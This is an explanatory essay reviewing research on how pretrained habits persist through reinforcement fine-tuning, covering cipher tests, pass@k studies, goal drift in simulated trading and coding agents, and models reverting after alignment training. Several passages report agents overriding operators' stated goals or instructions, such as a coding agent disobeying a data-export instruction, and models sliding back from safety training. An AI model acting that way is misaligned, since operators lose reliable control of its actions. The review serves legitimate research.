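A copied policy can leave traces even in a task with only one right answer. In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 3 "cat" becomes "fdw". Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words. A model trained to predict text might still do better on the ordinary sentence, because people write such sentences far more often.

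### Ciphers with improbable answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested this idea on the language models of the time. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. The models also did better on common tasks than on rare versions, such as making acronyms from the first letters of a list of words rather than the second letters.

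*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of these tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement to reason in steps before answering. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also did better with probable answers when decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists of words and swapping certain words with the ones before them. In all four tasks, it tended to use more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

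o1 improved most on the rare tasks. It got 100% of the first-letter acronyms right and 99.9% of the second-letter ones, though it used far more reasoning on the second kind. The gap in accuracy came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. With lists in which every word began with "i", o1 was better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. With ciphers, it did equally well on a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, and a shift of 12, which is rare, as long as the answer was a very probable sentence. With less probable answers, it did better on the shift of 13.

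These results fit the prior account, in which the fine-tuned policy is the copied policy reweighted by reward. Suppose a model sometimes makes mistakes, so the letters it has worked out favor the right word over a wrong one by only 4 to 1. If the right word is also nine times as common in that place, the combined odds are 36 to 1, and the model is right 97% of the time. If the wrong word is nine times as common, the odds are 4 to 9, and the model is right 31% of the time. When most practice problems have ordinary sentences as answers, this bias toward common words corrects more mistakes than it causes, so training on reward does little to remove it.

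The two-store account, in which a controller overrides an intact habit, predicts nearly the same errors. Even overwriting the habit could explain them if reward training rarely involved improbable text. McCoy and colleagues also compared o1 with older models, not with the model OpenAI started from, so their results show that a bias is present after reward training but not how much of it the training removed.

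Rare outputs may be hard for other reasons too. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that predates o1, on shift ciphers. At a shift of 3, it decoded 100% of the texts made of English words and 28% of those made of nonsense words. When asked to encode texts, it got 64% of the English ones right and 4% of the nonsense ones. Encoding produces gibberish in both cases, so an improbable output can't explain this second gap. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorized what common words look like in this cipher.

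The reward might also favor common text if it comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that all ten reward models tested gave higher scores to more frequent words on a prompt about what is "best". Much of this was because positive words are common. After the researchers adjusted for that, the pattern held in only two models on the "best" prompt, but in eight on a prompt about what is "worst". A fine-tuned model's bias toward common words may therefore come partly from the reward. This explanation is less likely for ciphers if a program checked the answers during training.

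### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the cipher test on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, so it isn't known whether they have the same gap. The closest newer experiments test related weaknesses.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions in which a familiar association points to the wrong answer. One example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. On 500 of these everyday questions, the error rate was 3.6% for a Gemini model, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a second test, models chose between two similar scientists, given a description that fitted both and a fact that ruled one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, and many of the errors came from models that had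 the relevant facts right when asked about them separately.

So the models often had the knowledge but did not use it, as one would expect if a copied association were competing with the prompt. But Hu and colleagues chose questions likely to elicit such errors, and they did not test the base models. Their mathematical argument that frequency causes the errors also assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the model's preference between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

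Rare programming languages produce a much larger gap. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on the same 80 problems in several languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five obscure languages. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects labeled Python and about 2,000 labeled Brainfuck, one of the five. However, Brainfuck's inventor made it difficult on purpose, giving it only eight commands. The comparison between shifts of 12 and 13 is better evidence about frequency, because the two ciphers are about equally hard.

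The gap nearly disappeared for the strongest model when it could use tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), models could run and correct their programs, and GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. For Brainfuck, it often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. With such programs banned, its score fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. A sensible human programmer might also generate the code with Python, so doing so is not evidence of a habit. But a model can have trouble writing rare text directly and still get the right result, so tests of finished work may miss a bias that the cipher test would find.

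### Whether reward adds abilities

None of those studies compares a model with the same model before reinforcement fine-tuning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for models trained on mathematics, code and problems with images, where a program could check the answers. It examines whether reward had taught the models to solve new problems or had only made them more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

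Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem X in 30% of attempts and problem Y in 2%, and reward training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%.

| | Average success in one attempt (pass@1) | Solved at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16% | 93% |
| After reward training | 45% | 55% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt but much worse with a hundred. On problem Y, the base model has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of at least one success in 100 attempts, while the trained model has a 10% chance. To estimate pass@k more precisely, the researchers took more than k samples and calculated how often a random group of k would include a correct one. For example, if one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimated pass@2 is 0.5.

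Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in many models. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on new mathematics problems during training.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
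|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They also compared which of 30 competition problems each model could solve. The base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions to two of the problems. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because most of the hardest problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning when the researchers checked by hand.

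They concluded that the base model's abilities limit what such training can achieve, but some of their own results do not fit the claim that base models always do better with enough attempts. When they compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the trained models slightly beat the base model on the new problems at 256 attempts, and all six beat it on an easier benchmark. The differences were small, mostly around one percentage point or less.

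The large gains in single-attempt accuracy favor the prior account, since reward mostly raised the probability of solutions that the base model already produced. Pure reweighting can't explain the losses, though, because no problem would become harder if training only made each problem's right answers more likely and its wrong ones less likely. A more likely cause is that training on some problems changes the weights used for others. The model made eight attempts at each problem, so a problem it solved 2% of the time would have no correct attempts in 85% of batches. Those batches produce no update in favor of the right solution, while updates from other problems continue. With 32 attempts per problem, pass@k fell a little less, as this explanation predicts, although that run was also shorter.

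Reduced randomness explains part of the loss. A reward-trained model gives more similar answers each time, so extra attempts help it less. But even when its outputs were made as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. Adding a weak KL penalty, which might have preserved more of the base model's variety, made the result at 128 attempts much worse. This fits poorly with a simple version of the prior account, although it comes from only one setting of the penalty.

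Unlike training with reward, training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, produced a model that beat its base model at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds on this difference to answer Yue and colleagues. The method first uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve. It then gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and finally uses reinforcement learning to make the new solutions reliable. Success rates rose for both one attempt and 256 attempts, in base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

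That result shows that training which includes reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but not that reward alone can, because the new methods came from the teacher. Yue and colleagues also left open whether a model given far more training with reward would eventually overtake its base model, and the models they trained were small next to the leading ones of 2026. Their finding is good evidence about short training runs on problems with a single reward at the end, but weaker evidence about any permanent limit.

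### Why reward changes a model less than copying does

When engineers train a model on one new task, it often gets worse at others. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much this happens under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

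Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of other abilities, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only when the model lost much of its earlier ability, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out why, they built a small version of the problem. A network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, when shown a 4, it answers "4" half the time, "6" 10% of the time and "9" 40% of the time. If it is rewarded for even answers, it can earn full reward by dropping "9" and keeping the other two in proportion, which gives "4" with probability 0.83 and "6" with probability 0.17. Training it on examples that label every even digit "0" is just as correct, but forces it to adopt an answer it hardly ever gave.

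The paper then measures how far each trained network moved from the original on the new task, using KL with the two policies swapped. This KL is especially large when the new policy stops doing something the old one did often. It closely predicted the loss of an older skill, recognizing pictures of clothing. A simple curve accounted for 96% of the variation in the small networks and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much weaker predictor.

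Reward was not needed to limit forgetting. When the small network was trained to copy the correct labels that would change it least, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In language models, a method that copied only the model's own correct answers did about as well as one that also penalized the wrong ones. A model trained with penalties for wrong answers, but on examples from elsewhere, forgot about as much as one trained by ordinary copying. The protection therefore comes from training on the model's own outputs, which already have a fair probability under the copied policy.

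The prior account predicts this result on the new task. The results on other tasks fit overwriting, because a single network loses old skills when training changes it enough. They count against the idea that fine-tuning always builds a separate controller and leaves the copied behavior alone, since such a controller should preserve old skills whatever examples it learned from. But benchmarks can't show whether a skill is gone or only suppressed, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know how larger changes on one task disrupt another. They also did not test the largest models.

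### A Minecraft player with and without the penalty

The clearest test of the KL penalty outside language comes from Minecraft. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to clone human players from about 70,000 hours of online video, but the videos did not record the players' key presses. So they paid people to play while software logged their keys and mouse, and trained a network on about 2,000 hours of this play to infer the actions from the video. They used this network to label the online videos, then trained a second network to clone the labeled behavior.

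The cloned player could chop down trees, turn logs into planks and occasionally build a crafting table, which is needed to make better tools. It was then trained to imitate more videos of the first few minutes of play, and fine-tuned with reward to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes. Making one usually takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes. The player earned reward for each item needed along the way, from logs to iron to diamonds.

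| Starting point | KL penalty | What the player learned to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | No | Almost nothing, not even logs reliably |
| Clone of all the videos | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces |
| Same, plus more cloning of early play | Yes | Diamonds in almost 20% of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
| Same, plus more cloning of early play | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

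Without the penalty, the player learned to reliably collect the four items that the clone could already make, then stopped progressing after about 100,000 games. Baker and colleagues think it forgot the later skills before it could use them. For example, the videos had shown people smelting iron in furnaces, but the player could get no reward for smelting until it had learned to get iron ore and build a furnace, so nothing in the training kept it from forgetting the skill before then.

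The penalty protected such skills by pulling the player toward the clone wherever reward did not yet favor one action over another. The researchers chose it for this purpose, which closely matches the prior account. They also reduced its weight after each round of training, from 0.2 to about 0.03, so that the player could eventually depart from human habits. The run without the penalty is consistent with overwriting, because if a separate store had kept the copied skills intact, the player should have been able to use them once it had a crafting table.

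The player trained without the penalty may have failed for reasons other than forgetting. Its run used a learning rate about seven times lower, because at the usual learning rate it did not even learn to collect logs. Each result also comes from a single training run. And the penalty had replaced the bonus for varied behavior that engineers often use to make an agent explore, so the player without it may have kept its old skills but stopped trying new things. The researchers inferred the forgetting from the player's lack of progress. Giving it iron ore and a furnace would have helped to separate these explanations.

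The successful run is also relevant to the dispute about new abilities. The clone never completed the whole sequence needed to smelt iron, let alone make a diamond pickaxe, so it would have scored zero on a pass@k test with any practical number of attempts. Reward training succeeded because each item earned a reward, and each new item put the player in a situation where another copied skill became useful. The individual skills came from the videos, as the failure of the random network suggests, but reward training combined them into the full routine. Yue and colleagues' models were rewarded only for the final answer, which makes this kind of step-by-step extension much harder.

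The Minecraft result is compatible with that of Shenfeld and colleagues, whose models forgot very little without a penalty, because the two experiments measured different skills. Shenfeld and colleagues tested abilities that had little to do with the new task, while the Minecraft player apparently lost skills it would have needed next in the same game. The mathematics models of Yue and colleagues also lost rare solutions to the kind of problem they were training on. Reward without a penalty may therefore leave distant parts of the copied policy almost unchanged while weakening the less common behavior closest to what is rewarded.

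## What trained agents do when their goal is changed

Experimenters test whether a rat's behavior is a habit by changing what the rat wants and seeing whether it carries on as before. Researchers have run similar tests on language models by changing a model's goal in the middle of a task, altering a familiar puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong, and training a model to undo its earlier training. The old behavior often persists, but its persistence can usually be explained without a value-free habit.

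### A fund manager with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's main goal was to hold stocks with low carbon emissions, but it first had to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion. It then had to switch at once to cutting emissions, which included selling the high-emission stocks it had bought. Nobody told the model when the fund reached the target, so it had to keep checking. The researchers set in advance when this would happen, varying the length of the profit phase from 2 to 64 trading quarters.

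Two scores measure drift from the main goal over the next ten quarters. The first covers purchases. A model that spends 90% of its budget on low-emission stocks when that is its only goal, but 50% after a profit phase, scores 0.4. The second covers the high-emission stocks the model failed to sell. Both scores range from 0, meaning no drift, to 1, the maximum.

Longer profit phases led to more drift in all four models, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs and kept a few old ones only in the hardest conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought almost none unless the researchers added emails and news articles in favor of profit, but it kept more of its old stocks as the profit phase lengthened. GPT-4o drifted more than Haiku on both scores after 32 and 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini already drifted substantially after 16 quarters.

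Each model generated its profit phase only once, and 20 test runs continued from that same history, so one unusual history could have affected all 20 of that model's runs.

Ambiguous instructions don't explain much of this drift. In a separate experiment with no switch, where the only goal was profit and the emails argued for lower emissions, a plain statement of the goal led to purchase scores between 0.51 and 0.93. Nearly all of that drift disappeared when the models were told to completely ignore emissions. The switching experiment always used this stronger wording, and most of the models drifted anyway.

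A model's ability probably matters more than which model wrote the history it continues. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Sonnet, and Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued a history written by GPT-4o mini. But most of these differences were not statistically significant, and Sonnet did much better than GPT-4o mini with either history.

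### Longer practice and overtraining

The longer the models had practiced a behavior, the more they persisted in it after their goal changed, much like Adams's overtrained rats. But an overtrained rat carries the habit in its brain and will press again when it returns to the cage, whereas the models' weights never changed. When Arike and colleagues deleted the conversation and left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase, so the effect of a longer profit phase came from something in the conversation.

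To find the cause of the drift, the researchers first replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. Next, they kept the messages the models had received but replaced the models' replies with meaningless sentences. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, presumably because the models began to imitate them instead of trading.

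This experiment best distinguishes value-free repetition from reliance on a cached value, which is a stored estimate of reward. In the original version, buying profitable stocks was both frequent and successful, so a model might have repeated it for either reason. The meaningless replies had not been rewarded, so adding more of them should increase repetition if the model tends to repeat frequent actions, but not if it relies on a cached value.

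The evidence is only suggestive, as Arike and colleagues say. The models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here too, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A long history of nonsense might also disrupt a model in other ways. The models were copying from their context, as Gemma 2 2B did when it pressed the most common button. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* reports that agents attend strongly to their own previous responses, which might explain how this copying happens.

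A closer parallel to overtraining would be repetition during training, which changes the model's weights. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes such a test. Researchers take a recorded step from one task and swap in a different task for which the recorded action is wrong, perhaps because it picks up the wrong object, leaving the rest of the context unchanged. They then measure how often the model still takes the old action at successive points in supervised fine-tuning. This training copies actions without reward, so if the model took the old action more often as training went on, that would be close to overtraining in the repetition theory's sense. But the unchanged context can still contain clues to the old task, and the model might be following those.

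### Histories inherited from another model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models but put the low-emissions goal first and the profit goal second. The newer models consistently detected when to switch goals. Most then drifted little, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted more.

The researchers also had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after it should have switched goals. When the first phase lasted 16 quarters, only GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift. After a first phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old environmental stocks.

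These models had read a record of another model's actions rather than acting themselves, so neither a habit nor a cached value of their own can explain the drift. Copying from the context could explain it in both studies. A fixed preference learned in fine-tuning is a poor explanation, at least for GPT-4o mini, which pursued profit for too long in the first study and low emissions for too long in the second.

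The agents may have left the stocks unsold partly through oversight. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to state its goal at the end of one run in the original study, it then recommended selling the high-emission stocks it still held. Menon and colleagues also tested whether it helped to state in the prompt that the available budget included existing holdings. GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistently correct behavior, while most other models changed little.

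In another test, the researchers replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with low emissions after 15 quarters, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Sonnet usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. Extra reasoning may have helped Sonnet switch, much as extra time helps people override a habit. But the context was also arguably ambiguous, because it combined an instruction to cut emissions with a long record of profit-seeking.

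The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room where the models had to put patients in order, most models recovered fully from their inherited histories.

### Values that pull in one direction

A value learned in fine-tuning should make a model depart more readily from some goals than from others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found this pattern. They gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, with an instruction that favored one value over another and code comments that argued for the opposite.

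In one test, the instruction told GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for speed, while the comments argued for security. The model followed the instruction in every run at first, but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It drifted much less when the instruction favored security and the comments favored speed. In a test of privacy against usefulness, it almost always obeyed an instruction to export raw user records until comments argued for privacy, and then it almost always disobeyed.

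A learned value explains this asymmetry better than repetition does. If the model anonymized records only because its training data contained many examples of doing so, it should sometimes have anonymized them without the comments. But some comments looked like mandatory notices from lawyers or auditors, and the model may have treated them as newer instructions with more authority. Grok Code Fast 1 also showed a different pattern, drifting away from privacy.

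### Customers and programmers who change their minds

In *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), simulated customers change their request partway through a conversation. The table shows how often each model acknowledged the new request without transferring the customer to a person.

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.2% | 89.5% |
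| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.6% | 53.5% |

Rana and colleagues report that Gemini often continued with its old plan for several turns. However, the score counts every transfer to a person as a failure, so it can't distinguish persisting with the old plan from giving up. The benchmark also doesn't vary how long a model has worked on the first request, which a comparison with overtraining would require.

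Models from late 2026 still have difficulty with change. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a coding agent in the middle of a task and continued from there twice, once as planned and once after a change. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67% to 25%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 62% to 18%.

Only 10 of the 120 scenarios revise the goal. Many of the others change the code, the tools or the available information, so most of this drop can't count as persistence with an old goal. An agent could also fail for deleting a colleague's valid work or not checking the latest information, even if its program passed the original tests.

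The most relevant result comes from an experiment on five of the systems. Huang and colleagues told the agent about the change, then also let it look up the current state, and finally also deleted the dialogue from before the change. In four of the five systems, the deletion helped more than either earlier step, which shows that the old dialogue interferes. But even with all three kinds of help, at most 18% of cases succeeded in both continuations, so most failures had other causes.

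Only some systems did worse when the goal changed later. GPT-6 Astra's rate of success in both continuations was 20 points lower after a late change than after an early one, while GLM-5.3-Flash's was 3 points higher. Overtraining would predict a drop after a late change, but the longer context and different remaining work could also cause one.

### The familiar puzzle with a changed condition

In a famous puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made the first pair permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. One reasoning model treated "permanently" as "temporarily" and gave the Fibonacci answer.

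The test used 80 such puzzles, based on ten originals. The table compares standard models or modes with counterparts that reason at length before answering.

| Model | Correct, standard | Correct, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |

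Weak ability can't explain the Qwen3 results, because the reasoning and standard modes belong to the same model. Qwen3-32B also misread the puzzles less often in reasoning mode. A judge model found that its early reasoning took account of the changed condition in 96% of attempts, compared with 84% in standard mode. When it did take account of the change, it answered correctly only 38% of the time in reasoning mode, compared with 74% in standard mode.

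Copying from context may be part of the reason. Once a model has written a few lines of the familiar solution, they become part of the text it continues. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning that ended in a wrong answer grew more similar to the original solution as it went on. So longer reasoning can help a model adopt a new goal, as it did for Sonnet 4.5 in the trading test, but it can also lead the model back to an old pattern.

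A model might also mistake a strange condition for a typo. Qwen3-32B solved 73% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 30% of the versions with altered conditions. When the researchers added reminders to follow the wording, including an assurance that it contained no typos, the model solved between 36% and 43% of the altered problems. Suspicion of a typo therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not most of them. The altered problems may also have been harder than the originals. This is less of a concern with the puzzles, because the alterations made them easier.

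*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) finds the same kind of error in newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 98.8% of riddles with a trick but only 30.1% of versions with the trick removed. Models often still looked for a trick in those versions.

| Model | Used trick reasoning when there was no trick |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% |
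| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% |

The estimates are imprecise (57% to 90% for Opus), but Gemini 3.1 Pro's result shows that models trained on text don't have to make this error. Greater ability alone doesn't prevent it. *MedEinst* (2026) tested models on medical cases where a subtle detail rules out the obvious diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the obvious diagnosis 61% of the time, and less capable models did so less often.

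Either a value-free habit or a cached value could explain these mistakes. The classic solution follows the classic puzzle many times in the training text, and it would also earn reward whenever the puzzle appeared in reinforcement fine-tuning. None of these studies varies frequency and reward separately. A test could do so by using answers that are common in text but that graders always marked wrong, such as popular myths. If the answers that appeared more often in the text still produced more mistakes after equal amounts of corrective training, that would favor a value-free habit.

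### Training in the opposite direction

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest claim that copied behavior survives later training. It compares pretraining and fine-tuning to two springs joined end to end, with pretraining as the much stiffer one. When further training pulls on both, the weaker spring stretches more. In the paper's mathematical model, the language model's fit to each earlier dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning set, the fit to the fine-tuning set worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text.

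The derivation treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last, and recent examples may influence the model more than the same number of earlier ones, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model in three equal parts and saved a version after each. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones (forward) and later versions on answers from earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower error in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the errors were 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. But the two directions used different answers, and some may have been easier to predict. Some gaps were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

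In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues looked for a return to pretrained behavior, which they call rebound. They fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe conversations. Models with more positive or safe training did better at first, but after a little training in the opposite direction, their performance fell faster and ended up worse than that of the other models. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models approaching their pretrained behavior.

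Copying alone can explain the faster fall, because it pushes a model hardest toward actions the model rarely takes. A negative example gives a push of 0.99 to a model that writes negative reviews 1% of the time, and 0.80 to one that writes them 20% of the time. But the larger push alone would not make the more positive model become more negative than the other. In the customer-service example, the stronger habit still took more demonstrations to overcome.

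So the overtaking is the more interesting result, because it might mean that the pretrained behavior was still intact, which would fit the two-store account. But a model trained on 10,000 positive reviews has also had more practice with film reviews in general, which could help it learn negative ones faster. Comparing the pretrained behavior with an equally rare one that had never been common, as in the order-number test from the customer-service example, would give much better evidence of rebound.

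Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, which ranged from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The TinyLlama comparison resembles overtraining more closely than the trading experiment does, because the extra practice is in the weights. But more pretraining also makes a model more capable, so it may learn from the opposing examples more quickly.

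None of these experiments used reward, so a cached value learned from past rewards can't explain a return to pretrained behavior, though copying without reward might. But Miller and colleagues' 2019 habit model doesn't predict an especially fast return, because a habit whose strength has fallen from 0.95 to 0.10 grows back no faster than one that has never been above 0.10. A rebound would be evidence for a second store of behavior, which the model's update rule doesn't include.

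Because Ji and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, their results also don't show whether a model would lose behavior learned from reward in the same way. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the rebound. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and suggests that models revert mainly because of the training examples that differ most from their current predictions. Those examples also produce the largest updates in ordinary copying, whether or not the model has an older behavior to revert to.
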